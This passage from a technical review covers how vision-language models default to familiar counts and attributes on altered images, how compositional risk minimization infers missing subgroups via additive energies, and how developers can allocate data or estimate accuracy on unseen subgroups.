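| Warning the model that some images are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before it answers | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increasing the model's internal attention to the counted parts | 14 | 3.3 points |

The last of these supports their argument most directly, because it gives the model no new information. But each gain is at most about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images, and the figure for attention uses the best of 12 settings for each model. The prior clearly matters, but it is uncertain how many of the errors a model could correct with the information it already has.

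Larger models did better in most of the open-weight families, but the two commercial models scored below the best open-weight ones. Alzahrani and colleagues switched reasoning off in the main comparison and didn't test the stronger models that both companies offer.

### Extra legs and invented patterns

Scores were much lower a year earlier, when Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on seven tasks in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. The models made no mistakes on ordinary versions of the familiar subjects. On the altered test images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual count or the answer the familiar subject would suggest.

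| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting the legs of animals with an extra leg | 2.1% |
| Counting the elements of altered car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
| Counting stars or stripes on altered flags | 9.3% |
| Counting chess pieces after one is removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Counting the rows and columns of altered game boards | 2.3% |
| Judging original and altered optical illusions | 50.9% |
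| Counting shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |

The score for illusions raises the average but is no better than guessing, since those questions have yes-or-no answers and half of the images are unaltered. The other six tasks average 11.4%. The higher score of 49.5% in *CounterCount* doesn't measure progress, because that newer test uses different images and has four answer choices.

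To test whether the errors came from perception or from the prior, Vo and colleagues examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier on the output of its vision component to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. The classifier was 95.3% accurate, while the full model performed at chance and reported four legs for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the model detects the extra leg but its language component overrides the evidence.

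A shortcut could explain part of this result. To make the five-legged images, an image generator draws the normal animal and then edits it to add a leg, so these images may contain traces of editing that the classifier could use without counting legs. The full model was also only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, so it was bad at counting even without prior knowledge that could mislead it.

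Another experiment points to both causes. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their test images, the average accuracy of the five main models rose by 21.1 points, to 38.1%, and the share of biased answers fell by 40.6 points. Familiar surroundings evidently encourage the usual answer. But only about half of the answers that were no longer biased became correct, and the rest were wrong in other ways. Logo size also matters, since models scored 17.6% on shoe logos and 0.4% on car logos, which take up much less of the picture.

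Models can form a misleading expectation from the image itself, without having learned it in training. Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, in which the number of shapes in a cell depends on its position, and changed one cell to break the pattern. In 43% of their answers, the models gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested. They can't have learned that number from the web, so they must have inferred it from the rest of the grid.

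Models that their developers had trained to count, including one with only two billion parameters, did somewhat better, reaching 36% accuracy. Showing o4-mini examples of animals with extra legs did not help, and its responses sometimes included doubts about whether the examples were labeled correctly.

### Birds with one changed attribute

Counting is itself difficult, so errors on altered counts are hard to attribute to a single cause. Naming the colour of a bird's crown is an easier task. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 synthetic images of 33 bird species, each image with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Blue jays and yellow crowns are both common in bird photographs, so only the combination is missing.

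Image generators have the same difficulty as the models under test. When Bader and colleagues prompted one for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it produced an ordinary blue jay. They therefore had it generate two images at once from the same random starting point, one of a blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the generator's outputs for the two images wherever these were similar, and they let the images diverge gradually. They made 500 images per pairing and kept the 50 that another multimodal model, InternVL-2.5, rated most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked samples of these images.

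The main score is the percentage of images in which a model detects the new attribute. A second score is the percentage in which it does not report the old one. Bader and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of visible attributes and then use it to name the species, and models of the CLIP type:

| Model | Detects the new attribute | Does not report the old one |
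|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Best model in that family | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| Best CLIP-type model | 46.8% | 77.6% |
| People, on the CLIP-type task | 92.4% | 97.3% |

The concept bottleneck model was 95.9% accurate on the same kinds of attributes in real photographs of the training species. Its labels help explain the difference, because they gave every photograph of a species the same attributes. The model could therefore get them all right by recognizing the species, without examining the crown. But labelling each photograph separately did not solve the problem, and it lowered detection of the new attribute to 32.8%.

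Bader and colleagues point out that all the concept models detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would, but this comparison makes the models look worse than they are. One model scored 0.4% on new attributes and 100% on old ones, which means that it hardly ever reported any of these attributes. CLIP-type models choose one attribute from a group, so guessing would detect the new attribute only 9.3% of the time. Measured against that rate, they detect much of what has changed, but they also choose the old attribute two to three times as often as guessing would, which suggests a prior based on the species.

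Generally poor perception of the attribute is a less likely explanation. InternVL-2.5 named the new attribute correctly in every image that passed the filter, so at least one multimodal model can detect the change. Because of this filter, InternVL-2.5 itself cannot be scored fairly on the test.

### How absent the altered objects are

It is hard to be sure that an altered object was absent from training. Animals with extra legs, for example, could have appeared on the web in fantasy art, jokes or earlier benchmarks. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a similar benchmark with original and altered versions of each image, does not assume that its generated images are unseen or unbiased.

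Image generators have trouble producing these pictures, which is indirect evidence that such pictures are at least rare. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 generated candidates for altered counts were good enough to use, compared with 120 of 135 for altered colours. Some images were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality, so these rates don't measure rarity directly.

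Absence from the training data may not be the main cause of these errors. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added, even though web photographs surely show more three-legged dogs and cats than five-legged animals. An extra leg is easier to notice than a missing one, which could explain the difference. Either way, having some examples in the training data did not stop the models from relying on a strong prior, just as 56 waterbirds on land did not stop a network from relying on the background.

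## Inferring a missing subgroup, or collecting a few examples of it

Any guarantee for a subgroup without training examples needs an assumption beyond the training losses. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) assume that the evidence for an animal and the evidence for its setting combine in a simple way. They show that a classifier can then infer some pairings of animal and setting that never occur in training, although the animal and the setting each do. Their method, CRM, can't infer a setting that is missing from training altogether, so developers usually need new examples of it.

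### Energies that add up

Mahajan and colleagues treat the label as one more attribute, so each photograph belongs to a pair such as "dog, grass". They assume that the photographs $x$ of a pair with label $y$ and setting $a$ follow an additive energy distribution:

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)}\, e^{-E(x,y) - E(x,a)}$$

An energy is a number that is low when the photograph fits an attribute value. $E(x, \text{dog})$ is low for photographs of dogs, and $E(x, \text{grass})$ for photographs of grass. A photograph is likely under "dog, grass" only if the sum of these two energies is low. $Z(y,a)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

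The energies can be almost any functions of the photograph, including the outputs of a deep network. But no energy can belong to a pair of attributes, so the model has no term specific to dogs on grass.

In the earlier training set that lacks only dogs on grass, the missing distribution then follows from the other three, apart from a constant:

$$\log p(x \mid \text{dog, grass}) = \log p(x \mid \text{dog, indoors}) - \log p(x \mid \text{cat, indoors}) + \log p(x \mid \text{cat, grass}) + \text{const}$$

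A two-dimensional example from Mahajan and colleagues applies to the cats and dogs. Each photograph has two features with variance 1. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second averages 1 indoors and −1 on grass. A photograph at (−1, −1) is a typical dog on grass. Apart from a constant that all the groups share, its log density is −2 among dogs indoors, −4 among cats indoors and −2 among cats on grass. The formula gives −2 + 4 − 2 = 0, the highest possible value, so the photograph fits "dog, grass" perfectly.

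If the three training groups are equally common, the best possible classifier for the training data gives this photograph a 53% probability of being a cat. Adding the inferred fourth group, with all four equally common, changes the prediction to an 88% probability of being a dog.

### The discrete affine hull

Which pairings can be inferred is a question about vectors. Write each group as a list of zeros and ones in the coordinates cat, dog, indoors, grass. Dogs on grass are then dogs indoors minus cats indoors plus cats on grass:

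$$(0,1,0,1) = (0,1,1,0) - (1,0,1,0) + (1,0,0,1)$$

The weights are 1, −1 and 1, which add up to 1. In general, if $\sigma(z)$ is the list for group $z$, the discrete affine hull of the training groups $z_1, \dots, z_k$ contains every group $z$ for which

$$\sigma(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \sigma(z_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i = 1$$

The weights can be negative. The word "discrete" means that only real groups count, and not mixtures such as half a cat indoors.

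Snow adds a fifth coordinate. If no training photograph shows snow, that coordinate is 0 in every training group, so it is also 0 in any weighted sum of those groups. Cats in snow and dogs in snow both have a 1 there, so neither is in the hull. A dog breed that never occurs in training is outside the hull for the same reason. The earlier set of 2,000 photographs, however, includes dogs in snow but no cats in snow. Cats in snow are in that set's hull because they equal dogs in snow minus dogs indoors plus cats indoors.

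With two attributes, an equivalent rule uses a graph instead of arithmetic. Each animal and each setting is a point, and two points are connected if training contains that pairing. A missing pairing is in the hull exactly when a path joins its two points. Dogs connect to indoors, indoors to cats, and cats to grass, so dogs on grass are in the hull. If training had only cats indoors and dogs on grass, no path would join cats to grass or dogs to indoors, so neither missing pairing would be in the hull. This kind of inference therefore fails when animals and settings are perfectly correlated.

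The hull grows quickly as groups are added. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, and 65 suitable pairings are enough to reach all 360 possible pairings, because 65 links can connect 66 points (the 60 classes plus the six contexts). If SubpopBench's version lacks only about 11 pairings, the missing ones are all in the hull. With ten two-valued attributes, 11 suitable groups can reach all 1,024 combinations.

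Developers seldom get to choose the most useful groups, so Mahajan and colleagues also consider groups drawn at random. For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, they show that

$$2cd\,(m + 1 + \ln d)$$

draws are enough to reach every combination with probability at least $1 - 1/c$. Ten attributes with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and about 2,660 draws would cover them all with 90% probability. But each draw stands for a whole group whose distribution the classifier learns exactly, which in practice requires many examples.

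### The theorem and its limit

The main theorem applies when the model and the true distributions both have the additive form. If the model matches the true distribution of every training group, it also matches the true distribution of every group in the hull.

To prove this, take a training group on which the two distributions agree. The learned energies for that group must add up to the same total as the true ones, apart from a constant $C(z)$ that doesn't depend on the photograph. The total for a new group in the hull is a weighted sum of the totals for training groups, so the learned total differs from the true one by

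$$\sum_i w_i\, C(z_i)$$

This is also independent of the photograph. It multiplies every probability by the same factor, and $Z$ removes that factor because probabilities must add up to 1, so the two distributions are identical.

Mahajan and colleagues claim that this result is sharp, meaning that extrapolation stops at the hull. Suppose again that training has only cats indoors and dogs on grass. Adding any function $h(x)$ to the energy for "cat" and subtracting it from the energy for "indoors" leaves the total for cats indoors the same, so the model fits the training data as well as before. But the total for cats on grass changes by $h(x)$. Many models can therefore fit the training data equally well and disagree about cats on grass. If a setting such as snow occurs in no training group, its energy is even less constrained, because it appears in none of the training totals.

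The argument rules out a guarantee based on additive energies alone, but it doesn't show that every trained network fails outside the hull. A pretrained backbone may already represent snow well, and the theorem doesn't account for that knowledge.

### How CRM classifies a photograph

Estimating the distributions directly would be impractical because $Z$ is a sum over all possible images. CRM avoids this by training a classifier in three steps.

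**Predicting the pair.** A backbone and a linear layer produce one energy for each attribute value, so there are four numbers for cat, dog, indoors and grass. Each pair in the training data gets the score

$$-E(x,y) - E(x,a) + \log p(y,a) - B(y,a)$$

where $p(y,a)$ is the pair's share of the training data and $B(y,a)$ is a bias that the classifier learns. The network trains with the usual loss, but has to answer "cat, grass" instead of just "cat". A classifier that predicts only the animal can count grass as evidence for "cat". Here grass has its own energy, and the network needs a separate one to recognize the cat.

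**Correcting the biases.** The bias takes the place of $\log Z(y,a)$. Training sets it for the three known pairs but provides no value for "dog, grass". CRM computes new biases for all four pairs from the $n$ training photographs:

$$B^*(y,a) = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{-E(x_i,y)-E(x_i,a)}}{S(x_i)}$$

Here $S(x_i)$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the training pairs. It is larger for kinds of photographs that are more common in training. Dividing by it corrects for how often each kind occurs, so the average estimates $Z$ without any photographs of the missing pair. The estimate will probably be noisy if hardly any training photographs resemble a dog on grass.

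At test time, CRM replaces the training shares with the expected test shares, or with equal shares if these are unknown, and uses $B^*$ instead of $B$. It then turns the scores into probabilities and adds up those with the same label. For the photograph at (−1, −1), the four probabilities are 78% for dogs on grass, 10.5% each for dogs indoors and cats on grass, and 1% for cats indoors. The total for "dog" is the 88% above.

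A second theorem shows that this procedure's final probabilities are exactly right on the test distribution if the first classifier's probabilities are exactly right on the training distribution, the test shares are known, and every test group is in the hull.

### Results with one group removed

Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM on five datasets in which every group has training examples. They removed one group at a time from the training and validation data, left the test data unchanged and averaged the results over all choices of group. NICO++ already lacks some pairings in training, so they only had to remove those pairings from its validation set. Removing the groups from the validation data as well avoids the validation-set objection to DPE.

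The comparison includes two methods that correct a classifier's scores, LC and sLA. Both allow for how common each label is with each attribute value in training. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | LC | sLA | CRM | CRM without corrected biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 42.3% | 75.5% | 75.3% | 78.7% | 55.7% |
| CelebA | 39.0% | 67.8% | 57.4% | 57.4% | 81.8% | 58.9% |
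| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.4% | 58.7% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 7.5% | 34.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 30.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.9% | 61.6% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 52.4% |
| NICO++ | 35.3% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 33.0% | 40.3% | 31.0% |

CRM has the highest score on every dataset. Its lead is largest on CelebA, at 14 points, and grows to 28.9 points in a version with five attributes. On NICO++, where the worst groups are tiny, its lead is only 3.6 points, and CRM's score alone has a standard error of 4.3 points.

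Without the corrected biases (last column), CRM loses 9 to 28 points and falls below standard training on three of the six datasets.

LC and sLA have no formula for missing groups, but they also do far better than standard training on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, perhaps because of their corrections. If every training photograph with grass shows a cat, the correction for grass already predicts "cat", so the network gains little by learning that link itself. It then learns to tell cats from dogs mainly from indoor photographs. This works if the features it learns indoors also distinguish the animals on grass, but it is less dependable than CRM. In the hardest MultiNLI case, with one particular group removed, sLA scored 19.7% and CRM 31.0%.

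Even CRM did not fully make up for the missing examples. With no group removed, it scored 86.0% on Waterbirds, 7 points higher than with one group missing, and 74.7% on MultiNLI, 16 points higher.

### What the inference costs

CRM needs an attribute label for every training example, which Mahajan and colleagues name as its main limitation. The method therefore can't run on ImageNetBG or Living17, which have no attribute labels. Even with labels, the unseen subclasses of Living17 would be outside the hull.

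The energy assumption can also be wrong. Suppose 50% of cats indoors are curled up, but only 10% of cats on grass and 10% of dogs indoors. Adding energies multiplies odds, so the predicted odds that a dog on grass is curled up are 1/9 × 1/9 ÷ 1 = 1/81, or about 1%. If 30% of dogs on grass were actually curled up, being curled up on grass would favour "dog" by 3 to 1, but the classifier would treat it as evidence for "cat" by about 8 to 1.

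With two animals and two settings, developers can't detect such a mistake from the training data, because additive energies can exactly reproduce any three distributions with full support, whatever the fourth one looks like. A larger table such as NICO++ has far more pairings than the 65 that the hull requires, so developers could check the assumption by withholding some of them, inferring them with CRM and measuring its accuracy there. The results on the other five datasets provide this kind of check, and they suggest that the assumption is often close enough to be useful.

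### What a few examples change

Some of the same results show the value of real examples. On the full Waterbirds data, where the smallest group has just 56 training images, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 87.3%. With one group removed, it was 42.3%, no better than standard training. The 42.3% is an average over removing each group in turn, including large ones, but most of the difference must come from having examples of the group to reweight.

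Once a subgroup has a few examples, the problem becomes attribute imbalance. Rebalancing the features brought a small gain on this problem in SubpopBench. If the new examples fill a missing pairing of class and attribute, a spurious correlation usually remains too, and rebalancing corrects that much better.

When some pairings are hard to photograph, the hull suggests that developers could collect only a few of them. To cover snow for 60 classes of objects, they could collect photographs of one class in snow and infer the other 59 pairings. With standard training this would be risky, because every snowy photograph would show the same class. The approach makes sense only with a method such as CRM, and only if the energy assumption holds.

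### A model of how to allocate data

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* addresses how many examples of each subgroup to collect. The usual goal is equal numbers, which can be expensive. The study examines whether other mixtures work as well and whether there is a faster way to reach one that does.

Its theory represents each attribute by a separate set of features with a normal distribution. For cats and dogs, one set depends on the animal and the other on the setting. The features of attribute $n$ have mean $\mu_n$ for one value and $-\mu_n$ for the other, with covariance $\Sigma_n$ in both cases. The separability

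$$m_n = \mu_n^\top \Sigma_n^{-1} \mu_n$$

measures how easily a classifier can tell the two values apart.

The best linear classifier for a given training mixture depends on two numbers. One is $\tau$, the weight on the setting relative to the weight on the animal, and the other is $b$, a general preference for "cat". Its accuracy on a subgroup is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau m_2 + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

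where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The sign $s$ is 1 for cats indoors and dogs on grass, and −1 for the other two subgroups. If all four subgroups are equally common in training, $\tau$ and $b$ are 0. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$, accuracy is then $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%, in every subgroup.

The allocation rule uses the average of the four accuracies, $A$, which is the accuracy on balanced test data. Three proportions describe the training mixture: the share of cats that are indoors, the share of dogs that are on grass, and the share of all photographs that show cats. The rule calculates how $A$ changes with each of them, and then moves the mixture a small step in the direction that raises $A$ fastest:

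$$\mathbf{p} \leftarrow \mathbf{p} + \delta\, \frac{\nabla A}{\lVert \nabla A \rVert}$$

Repeating this gives a target for data collection. A simpler version uses only the signs of the three derivatives, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the estimated separabilities.

In the model, many mixtures are nearly as good as a balanced one. The best tenth of the 117,649 mixtures had an average accuracy of at least 91.8%. An experiment on a synthetic version of Waterbirds with 9,000 images helps explain why. One background originally appeared with 98% of one bird type and 82% of the other. The rule changed these shares to about 87% and 89%, and made the two bird types almost equally common. It left one background much rarer than the other but removed most of the association between background and bird type.

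### Results of the allocation rule

The study compared the rule with moving straight towards balance. It used two synthetic image datasets, a subset of CelebA and a subset of CivilComments, with three starting mixtures for each. After 15 steps, the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Dataset | Start 1: rule / balance | Start 2: rule / balance | Start 3: rule / balance |
|---|---|---|---|
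| Waterbirds (synthetic) | 84.2% / 79.7% | 73.2% / 65.8% | 90.5% / 88.4% |
| UrbanCars (synthetic) | 57.9% / 50.9% | 40.8% / 29.9% | 49.3% / 45.9% |
| CelebA | 80.2% / 69.3% | 64.0% / 51.8% | 76.9% / 75.5% |
| CivilComments | 59.7% / 54.5% | 32.3% / 30.1% | 61.6% / 51.4% |

The rule does better in all 12 comparisons, by 1.4 to 12.2 points. These cases favour the rule, because the theory predicted a large difference between the two directions for their starting mixtures. For many other mixtures, the two directions are similar, so the rule would help little.

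The rule can also guide rebalancing. In the synthetic Waterbirds set, balancing the groups by removing images leaves 28 images per group, or 112 in total, while the rule's target leaves 454. Reported average accuracy over the groups was 77.7% with balancing and 90.1% with the rule. The balancing figure is doubtful because the reported worst-group accuracy is higher, at 83.7%, and the worst group can't be more accurate than the average. Repeating images of the rarer groups gives a more reliable comparison, in which the rule raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 54.1%.

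### Subgroups with a share of zero

The model in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* allows a subgroup's share of the training data to be zero, and its rule can still be calculated in that case. If cats indoors, cats on grass and dogs indoors each make up a third of the data, solving the model's equations with $m_1 = m_2 = 2$ gives an accuracy of about 73% on dogs on grass. Raising the share of dogs on grass to 5%, with the other three still equal, increases this to about 82%, so the first few examples of a missing pairing are valuable in the model.

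The experiments don't test this, since the smallest share in any starting mixture is 0.3%, or 28 of the 9,000 images in the synthetic Waterbirds set. The rule also needs estimates of $m_1$ and $m_2$, which the study obtains from a trained network's accuracy on all four subgroups. Developers without any labelled images of dogs on grass can't measure accuracy on that subgroup, so they would have to collect some for testing or borrow the estimates from a similar task.

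The model can help to correct a misleading association between setting and label, but not to decide how many photographs of a new setting to collect. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common and that no training photograph shows snow. The features for snow then carry no information about the animal, so the best classifier in the model gives them no weight and is just as accurate in snow as elsewhere. The rule would therefore assign no value to collecting snowy photographs. This follows from the assumption that the animal's features are known and look the same in every setting. The model also leaves out what a network fails to learn from too few examples.

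### Finding the gap without labels

Developers can only collect examples of a missing subgroup if they know it is missing. They often have many unlabelled photographs from where the classifier will be used, and several methods estimate the classifier's accuracy from these. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

Many methods rely on the classifier's confidence. For example, average thresholded confidence (ATC) uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold, and predicts that accuracy on the new data will equal the share of photographs whose confidence is above it. Another method, Agreement, compares the predictions of different models, since models that agree more often tend to be more accurate.

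Yu and colleagues used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranks models by their true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relationship and −1 means a reversed ranking. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Test data | Average correlation | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.71 | 9 |
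| Unseen camera-trap sites (iWildCam) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unseen camera-trap sites (*Recognition in Terra Incognita*) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land (Waterbirds) | 0.06 | 1 |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 0.04 | 0 |
| Women with disease (CheXpert) | −0.25 | 1 |

The NICO++ test held out whole backgrounds, so some attribute values were missing from training. Almost every method worked there, with ATC reaching 0.97. This result may not generalize, because no method was effective on the camera-trap data, where the test sites were also absent from training.

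The last three rows show subgroups that are rare in training but not absent. Yu and colleagues suggest that confidence is misleading here because of spurious correlations. A network that associates blond hair with women can be very confident that a blond man isn't blond. The methods worked fairly well on single classes of PACS, where there was no strong spurious correlation, which suggests that looking at only part of the data is not the problem in itself. Missing pairings create the same kind of correlation, often a stronger one, so these methods would probably fail on dogs on grass too, although the benchmark doesn't test that directly.

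A good ranking also has limited value for deciding what to collect. It can help developers choose between models, but it doesn't show whether the best one is accurate enough. Yu and colleagues gave the methods each subgroup as a separate test set, but developers who don't know about a subgroup can't separate it from the rest of their photographs.

Labelling a small random sample is a more dependable way to find a gap. In the earlier test set of 1,000 photographs, 2% show cats in snow, so labelling 150 random photographs gives a 95% chance of including at least one. Unfamiliar settings are often easier to spot than unfamiliar pairings. Cats appear in 20% of the set's snowy photographs, so developers who notice the snow and label only those photographs need 14 labels for the same chance.
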